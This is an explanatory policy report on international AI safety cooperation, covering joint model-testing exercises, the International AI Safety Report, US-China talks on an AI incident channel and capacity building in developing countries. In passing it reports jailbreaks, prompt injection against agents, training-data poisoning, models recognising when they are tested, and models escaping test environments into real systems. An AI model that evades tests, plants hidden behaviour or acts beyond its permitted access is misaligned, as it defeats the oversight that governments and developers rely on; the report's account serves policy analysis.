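The treaty that founded WAICO makes nobody responsible for testing AI models or collecting reports of accidents. Outside WAICO, an international network of state bodies already tests models jointly, and more than 30 countries and international organisations support a common scientific report on AI risks. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published much less about it than the network has about its tests.

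### The testing network

The US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States; China was not among them. Several members already had an AI safety institute, and the EU takes part through its AI Office.

The members agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries with fewer technical resources take part. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The new name describes a narrower task, the science of measuring what models can do. Washington probably finds this easier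 to support, because governments can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what counts as safe.

The network's first three joint exercises show how hard even that can be.

| Date | Led by | Models | What they tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers about a supplied text, and multilingual ability | Several |
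| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards against five kinds of harmful request | Ten |
| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | A mix of open and closed models | Agents' handling of sensitive data, fraud and hacking tasks | English and others |

The first exercise was a pilot to test whether different institutes would get comparable results from the same model. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the scores. For instance, one laboratory might show the model a few solved examples before each question, while another shows none.

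The techniques that hosting companies use to run a model more cheaply also affected the results. A common technique rounds the model's weights to shorter numbers, which saves memory but can change some answers. Two institutes can therefore test slightly different versions of a model while believing they tested the same one.

In the second exercise, the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

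The scoring was also unreliable. Human reviewers and another language model both judged the answers, and they sometimes disagreed. For example, a model may open with a refusal and then provide the information anyway, and a careless judge would mark that answer as safe. The participants concluded that future tests needed translations suited to each culture, better instructions for the automated judge and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

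The number of prompts also limits what such a test can show. If the prompts were spread evenly over ten languages and five harms, each combination had about 120. If a model answers 90 percent of those acceptably, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points between Korean and Malay on one type of harm could easily be chance.

Agents are even harder to test, because they take many steps and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 20-step task about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If a better tool or a clearer instruction raises its success rate at each step to 97 percent, it will finish about 54 percent of the time. Two laboratories with slightly different set-ups could therefore report very different abilities for the same model.

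For this reason, the participants in the third exercise focused more on problems of method than on the scores. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on hacking. The reports on the second and third exercises list participants from the other nine founding members but none from the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise.

#### What the network cannot do

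The network is not based on a treaty and cannot make a developer hand over a model. It didn't need that power in the second exercise, because anyone could download both models. But governments most need to know about closed models before their release, and each institute depends on its own arrangements to get access to those. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under the AI Act, whereas CAISI needs the developer's agreement.

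The network also cannot set a threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. Its members have no common threshold to apply, since the American threshold for hacking ability is classified and the EU's Code of Practice lets each company choose its own level of acceptable risk. If a joint test found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, each government would decide separately how to respond.

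The exercises are still useful. A regulator in Brussels can hardly rely on a test from Singapore or London without knowing how the testers ran the model and judged its answers. Shared methods would remove one good reason for the EU to refuse foreign results, though they would not oblige it to accept them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The network produces methods and test results, while the *International AI Safety Report* collects what researchers know about the risks of general-purpose AI. The report began after the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, leads it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Its backers include China, Britain and the EU. The United States supported the first edition but not the second, according to *Time* magazine.

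The experts concluded that safeguards had improved but still had serious limitations. Developers had made it harder to get harmful answers from their models, but people could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. An interim update from November 2025 reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards about half of the time. It also described research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to plant hidden behaviour.

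The experts recommended "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards at once, because no single one is reliable. A developer might filter what users type, check the model's answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. If each of three safeguards missed 10 percent of attacks and their failures were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get through. In practice the failures are often related, since a request in an unusual language may get past both the model's training and the filter, so the benefit is smaller. It is even smaller for open models, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

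The experts also found that testing before release had become less dependable, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested, a problem the UN's Panel later reported. Good laboratory results did not reliably predict how a model would behave outside the laboratory. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but most of their measures were voluntary.

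The report has no legal force and does not recommend specific policies. It gives officials from different countries an account of the evidence that Chinese, European and other experts have had a chance to criticise, which is more than most summit declarations provide. But it goes out of date quickly. The experts finished the second edition before the models of 2026 broke into real outside systems, so it probably understates how often safeguards and test environments fail.

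### China's counterpart to a safety institute

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives a detailed account of it, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources.

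CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development and calls the body an association. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first and means roughly "China AI development and *anquan* research network". "Network" is more accurate, because CnAISDA brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

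The British and American institutes were new government bodies with staff who test models. CnAISDA did not appear to do such testing in June 2025. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and also advised the government. Its leaders credibly claimed to have official support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, and Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. CnAISDA differs in that it shares the earliest institutes' focus on catastrophic risks but not their testing role.

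Some of its members do test models themselves. These tests range from checking for answers that China considers harmful to its national image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. A foreign institute that wanted to compare results would therefore have to approach a particular laboratory and ask which kind of test it had run.

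The arrangement benefits Beijing, which can take part in discussions of frontier risk without choosing one organisation to lead or imposing new duties on Chinese developers. The arrangement also gives foreign officials a point of contact outside the UN, where China usually prefers to discuss such matters. The people involved are well connected and include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

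Other Chinese bodies also work with foreign experts. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance worked with a Cambridge researcher on the World Internet Conference's 2025 report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list contributors from four CnAISDA members and from universities in Britain and Germany. Such projects help experts understand each other but do not give a foreign government access to a Chinese model or oblige anyone to report an accident.

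Contact with Washington is harder. Singer and colleagues expected that hawkish attitudes in both countries and uncertainty about CAISI's future would hinder it. When the two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026, they put economic officials in charge.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them near San Francisco the previous November. The delegations issued no joint statement. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on technology.

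The United States and China also had different ideas of what the talks were for. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage security risks. China seemed to see them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change.

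The most definite result of that period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though they created no way to verify that either country was complying.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Economic officials took over the talks this time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead for the United States (Chen, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026). China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first meeting was part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

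According to an analysis from Fudan University, a practical reason for this choice is that the trade negotiators meet often and so already have a working channel. The analysis also anticipates a drawback, that the talks may drift towards trade questions such as export controls. If chips and safety are on the same agenda, either side could withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on chips. Trade officials would also need specialists' help to judge whether a report about a malfunctioning model was serious.

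### Two texts for one agreement

The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the September summit. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese text followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

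They are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and both provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ in three details:

- **The technology.** The White House calls it "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, while China calls it "AI".
- **The status of the dialogue.** In the White House text the two countries "established" it. In the Chinese text they agree on its establishment.
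- **The date.** The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026".

The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Nothing in the Chinese text indicates such an agreement.

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, but researchers normally use it for AI that far exceeds human ability, which may not exist yet. If officials took the researchers' meaning, almost no accident today would count as an "SI incident". The two texts probably have the same scope, since they match so closely, but a written definition would settle the matter.

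A larger disagreement is over the purpose of the talks. On 28 September a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He answered that China wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global regulation of AI. Beijing therefore treats the bilateral talks as one part of a wider system that Washington rejects. The two governments can still share warnings without agreeing on how to govern AI worldwide, but their disagreement makes it harder to turn a bilateral practice into a rule for other countries.

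### Whether the November round took place

There is no public record of a separate round in November. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described this as a "new Shenzhen dialogue".

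A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In a single sentence of the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for better coordination against AI's safety risks and says that AI should always remain under human control. The account mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) likewise found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's version.

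Officials may have held the discussion during the Shenzhen summit, met privately or missed their deadline. China's commerce ministry announced the September round within days, so the lack of an announcement since Shenzhen suggests, but does not prove, that no comparable meeting took place.

On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement's scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an operator might break the first version but comply with the second.

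The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Xi's call for human control over AI is compatible with what Bessent described but much less specific. There is no agreed text, so the promise depends on each government's own account of the conversation.

In the same interview, Bessent called for American companies to keep their lead, which he described as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that week. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the military agreement. That may be right for a pledge that both armed forces have their own reasons to keep, but it is less convincing for an incident channel, where a government would have to tell its main competitor about a failure.

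### What a working channel needs

For an incident channel to work, officials have to know when to use it, whom to contact and what to expect in return. Few of these details are public.

| What the channel needs | Why | What is public in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of "incident" | Both sides must watch for the same events | Nothing beyond the words "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" |
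| A threshold | Officials must know which events are serious enough to report | Bessent has said "serious", without explaining it |
| Named contacts | A warning must reach someone who can act on it at any hour | Neither government has said who will staff the channel |
| A time limit | A late warning may be useless | Bessent expects swift notice, but there is no deadline |
| A duty to reply | The sender must know that the other side has understood | Nothing |

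The governments may have settled some of this in private. They would have good reasons to keep the contacts' names secret, but fewer to withhold the definition or the threshold, because companies and smaller governments would also need to know which events to report.

Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. In October 玉渊谭天, an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for the next round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. A Chinese source involved in the negotiations said September's talks had been short of time, so the governments had left the specific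 questions for November.

A recent accident shows why "incident" is hard to define. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington had nothing to report to Beijing if an incident means serious harm to China or the United States. But if the term covers an advanced model acting on real systems outside its operator's control, Washington should have warned Beijing, since the same model could have entered a Chinese website.

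Governments also depend on companies for information, because a ministry cannot warn another country about an accident that a developer has kept to itself or has not noticed. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and California has a similar rule, but the US federal framework is voluntary. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a British test environment in August, so British officials may well have known about it before Chinese officials did. A two-country channel that left out Britain would not have helped them tell Beijing.

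Asia Society, an American non-profit organisation, argues in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that each government needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, coordinate economic and security interests, and authorise a response. Without them, the presidents' support "produces a channel rather than a process". The United States has testers at CAISI, but the Treasury leads the talks and the NSA sets the threshold for hacking ability. China has capable laboratories in CnAISDA, but the association has no clear authority to speak for the state in an emergency.

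### The comparison with a nuclear hotline

Some commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche makes a version of this comparison in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He cites the crisis contacts between the two capitals as a precedent, but warns that the United States and China lack shared criteria for reporting an AI incident and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

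If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and started probing a Chinese electricity company's network, Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers. A quick message that the agent was out of control, with the addresses it was using and a way to block it, could prevent retaliation.

The original hotline supports part of this case. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It was a teletype link, not a telephone. The agreement did not define an emergency or oblige anyone to reply, but it specified the equipment and the routes, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The two countries used the link to explain their intentions to each other during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, so a channel can evidently be useful before anyone has written a threshold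 for using it.

But the hotline could work with so few rules because leaders used it to discuss crises they already knew about. The AI channel also has to carry warnings of events the other side may not know about. Two later agreements are closer models. In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It covers accidents that could release significant radiation across a border, lists the information a country must provide and requires prompt answers to further questions. China and the United States are both parties, so they have already accepted such duties for another technology.

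AI incidents are harder to verify than nuclear ones. Radiation detectors in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident before Moscow admitted it, and satellites can detect a missile launch. A cyberattack ordered by a government and one carried out by an escaped AI agent may look the same in the victim's records, and the government could claim its attack was an accident. A warning would be more believable if it came with technical evidence, such as the agent's logs, but these could reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it had found.

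Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has suggested starting by sharing limited technical information that does not expose sensitive details, though he thinks distrust could slow even this. Regular exchanges about minor failures would let officials test the channel and learn who answers it before they need it in an emergency.

A communication line with China does not guarantee that anyone will answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but the Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither side has said which channel officials should use if an AI system causes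 a military incident.

A warning also comes only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had put pre-release testing on the American agenda for November, although China's published summary of the dialogue did not mention it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

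## Access, training and applications as part of safety

Most countries that test AI models together have their own specialists. Many others import AI that nobody has checked for local use, and some of their governments argue that unequal access to AI is itself a safety problem. China has adopted this argument. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS writes that WAICO presents AI safety and governance as distributing capabilities to states that lack them.

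### Why access might count as safety

The argument starts from the premise that a model does not behave the same way everywhere. In the testing network's second joint exercise, which covered ten languages, safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. A chatbot that gives farmers sound advice on pesticides in English might recommend a harmful dose in Lao, because its training data included far less Lao text.

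The developer may never find that mistake, since it has most reason to test the languages and uses that bring in the most business. Laos would have to do the checking itself, and for that it needs people who can design a test, a computer that can run the model, and questions and answers in Lao. Song Haitao, a Shanghai researcher on the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Geneva Dialogue that developing countries generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, Xinhua reported. He added that AI agents had widened the gap.

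A government that cannot test has to take the supplier's word. It also has little influence on technical standards, because the committees that write them rely on test results and on the experts who attend. The standards may then leave out the failures that matter most in Laos, and a developer can follow them without checking for those failures. Brookings' *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* argues that the region's absence from international talks leaves it more vulnerable to risks from frontier models.

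A basic check need not take long. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 percent of its answers, a tester who asks n independent questions has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. That chance reaches 95 percent at about 300 questions. An agronomist who speaks Lao could write that many and mark the answers in a few weeks. If only one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, the tester would need about 30,000 questions for the same chance.

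One objection is that spreading AI does not make it safer. The harm a system does depends on how many people use it, how often it fails and how bad each failure is. If an aid programme brings a farming chatbot to ten times as many farmers and halves its error rate, five times as many farmers get dangerous advice. The programme may still be worth having, especially where farmers had no adviser before, but its benefit is better farming rather than safer AI. A government that calls all such work "safety" can report progress without testing whether any system is safe.

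As supporters of access can point out, AI will reach Laos with or without an aid programme, because farmers have phones and anyone can download an open model. This is a stronger reason to pay for testers, laboratories and language data than for more applications, which may arrive anyway. Judging whether an offer improves safety therefore requires knowing how much of it goes to people who can find a fault and have the authority to reject the product.

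### What the programmes offer

Xi Jinping made China's largest recent pledge in Shanghai in July 2026. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. He also promised centres for cooperation on AI applications with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

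If China divided the training places evenly among about 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than 40, or about eight a year. Eight people a year would help a small regulator substantially if they were trained to evaluate AI systems, but not if they had only learned to use a chatbot. China has published no budget for the pledge and has not said how many places are for evaluation or regulation. The centres and the projects under China's "AI+" initiative are for applications.

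The American AI Exports Program is openly a sales programme. In the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package. An American company has to lead each group, and the package must have five layers:

1. Hardware, such as chips, servers and cloud services
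2. Systems for preparing data
3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular fields, such as health or farming

The U.S. Department of Commerce then decides, in consultation with other agencies, whether the package serves the national interest. American officials present approved packages to foreign buyers as what the department calls a "menu". Approval can bring diplomatic support, priority in export licensing and referrals to federal lenders, but the department guarantees none of these. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally be American. A foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country.

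The safety requirements mostly concern cybersecurity. Applicants must describe how they will protect software and privacy, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards they will meet. They need not show that the model gives sound answers in the buyer's language, and training for local workers is optional. A health ministry could therefore buy a system that is well defended against hackers without learning whether its medical advice is right. Officials favour sales that could keep a buyer from choosing technology from a "country of concern", a category that includes China.

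The department had received 78 applications by 6 July 2026, when the International Trade Administration (2026) announced that decisions were still to come. The applications show that American companies are interested, but not whether any foreign government has bought a package.

The European Union's 2025 digital strategy offers partner countries investment that would come largely through Global Gateway, a programme that aimed to raise €300 billion in total between 2021 and 2027 for energy, transport, health, education and digital networks. The EU gives no separate figure for training AI evaluators abroad. Foreign regulators would also find it useful to read the safety reports that frontier developers send to the EU's AI Office, but they have no right to see them.

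At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for a capacity-building fund, which was still a proposal in July. Split evenly among 130 countries, that would be about $23 million each, enough to pay for a good testing team for many years but not much data-centre capacity. How the money is divided between testing and data centres therefore matters more than the total, and the UN has not published a breakdown.

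In their declaration, the governments that met in New Delhi supported several voluntary projects but committed no money. One project, the "Trusted AI Commons", is meant to collect testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. Leading developers separately promised to improve their evaluations in more languages. The commons and the developers' promise are among the few undertakings that deal directly with the farmer's problem in Laos, but neither obliges developers to fix problems found in testing.

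| Offer | Amount | Recipients | Delivery so far | Share for evaluation or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's July 2026 pledge | 5,000 training places; no published budget | Developing countries | Seven countries have a local version of the MAZU weather system; no published count of trainees | Not published |
| American AI Exports Program | No fund of its own | Foreign governments and companies | 78 applications by July 2026 | No share set; security is compulsory and training optional |
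| EU partnerships | No separate figure for AI | Partner countries | No separate figure for AI | Not published |
| UN fund | $3 billion sought | Developing countries | Still a proposal in July 2026 | Not published |
| New Delhi undertakings | No sum in the declaration | Open to all countries | No published figures | No money to divide; one project collects testing tools |

### Whether ASEAN can test a model

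The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has had offers from several partners and has its own AI safety network. Its leaders set up the network as a voluntary body on 26 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that they left ministers to work out how it would operate and who would pay for it.

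In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. He described the network as a platform for cooperation on matters such as capacity building (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). Malaysia expects foreign governments, companies and universities to help with training and research (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*).

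Japan made the offer closest to what the network needs. In the ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' *Joint Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two sides agreed to work together on an ASEAN programme for AI governance and safety testing, and on a partnership programme to build the network's capacity. They also plan to match the G7's code for AI developers with ASEAN's guide to generative AI. This could make it easier for regulators in Hanoi or Manila to compare a company's reports under the G7 code with the regulators' own guidance. The ministers did not specify a sum, a number of trainees or a deadline.

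China has promised ASEAN a centre for AI applications, and Malaysia evidently wants help with rules as well. In November 2026 it called for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China, particularly on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026).

ASEAN has also set up its first shared high-performance computer, which all members can use. ASEAN (2026) gives its speed as 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 × 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 75 years.

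Testing needs far less computing power. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. A test with 6,000 prompts, at 500 tokens for each prompt and its answer, would need 2.4 × 10^18 operations. If the computer has enough memory to hold the model, it could finish in about ten minutes at full speed, or an hour and a half at a tenth of that speed. Tests of agents take longer, and testing a closed model would still require its developer's cooperation. But for simple tests of open models, the region probably lacks testers and good questions more than computing power.

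Most of the region's known testers are in Singapore, the only ASEAN country among the testing network's founders. Singapore also attracted 80 percent of ASEAN's venture funding for AI between 2015 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* describes a pilot Singapore began in early 2025 that paired specialist testers with companies using generative AI.

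Singapore added several projects in 2026. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes a plan to accredit private testers, the first in Asia. Lee Li Ying's *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government signed an agreement with Microsoft in June on testing frontier models. In October the government released a starter kit that helps organisations check which tools an AI agent uses, what data it reaches and what it decides, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026).

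Singapore can therefore test a model, but there is no public record that the ASEAN network has done so. Singapore's testing skill also does not automatically extend to its neighbours. The joint exercise in ten languages included Malay but not Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer, Lao or Burmese. The network's members could start cheaply by using Singapore's methods on the shared computer, with questions and reviewers from each country.

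They would also need someone to act on the results. At a meeting during the New Delhi summit, Gobind warned that standards have no effect without an agency that can enforce them, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). If testers in Vientiane found that the farming chatbot recommended dangerous doses, a voluntary regional network could warn people, but only the Lao government could take the chatbot out of use.

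### Frontier risks and local harms

Some campaigners object that the discussion starts from the wrong dangers. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting that the Global Network Initiative helped to host. Many participants, particularly those from developing countries, were most concerned about harms that people already suffer, such as biased answers, discrimination and misinformation. They feared that too much focus on frontier risks would draw attention away from these harms. One example was an AI system that offered justifications for discriminatory social practices when users phrased their questions in certain ways.

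The complaint applies more to the American and EU programmes for testing frontier models than to the New Delhi summit, where leaders wrote more about access and skills than about catastrophic risks.

A common reply is that the same skills serve both purposes. To find out whether a model will explain in Khmer how to make a poison, a tester has to write realistic prompts, run them under fixed conditions and train reviewers to judge the answers consistently. The tester could use the same method to check medical advice in Khmer. In New Delhi, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank made the related argument that countries with little capacity could learn to defend their systems through exercises with large technology companies, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses.

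This reply holds only for the basic skills. Testing for biological weapons risks requires rare expertise and secure premises, while testing a welfare program for discrimination requires local data and knowledge of local law. A laboratory with three staff also has to decide what to test first. If a frontier developer or a foreign security agency funds the laboratory, its staff may never test welfare or farming applications. Recipient governments can reduce that risk by choosing some of the tests themselves.

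Tewari and Hickok report that participants preferred to start working together on the harms communities face now rather than wait for an agreed definition of safety. They also suggested that large institutions use their purchasing rules to demand safer products. For example, a health ministry could refuse to pay for a diagnostic system until the supplier shows test results for local patients. It could do this without a new AI law, and suppliers would find it harder to ignore several ministries buying together.

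### Open-weight models

Open-weight models make some of this easier. Blablová notes that low cost and permissive licences have helped Chinese open-weight models spread internationally. In Geneva, Song recommended open-source AI as a way for developing countries to build tools that suit local needs. A government can also test an open model without asking the developer, and no foreign official can switch off the government's copy.

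In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing. A ministry that used such an agent to sort its email could lose data because of one message with hidden commands.

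CAISI had an interest in the result because it is part of a department that promotes American AI. Developers have also replaced the models it tested. Blablová mentions jailbreak studies with similar results but does not name them. These findings do not show that open weights caused the difference, since developers can also train open models to refuse dangerous requests.

Users can damage an open model's safeguards by accident as well as remove them on purpose. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on harmless examples could weaken the safeguards of Meta's open model Llama 2. Llama 2 is old, but the result matters for countries that adapt foreign models to their own languages. A university that trains such a model on Lao farming manuals, for example, should repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the developer's results may no longer apply.

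The US export programme will not help with Chinese models, because the Commerce Department refuses any package that includes an open-weight model from a country of concern. A ministry that already uses one would have to replace it or get help elsewhere. A ministry that runs its own copy also has to follow reports of new flaws and install the fixes, which the developer of a closed model does for its customers.
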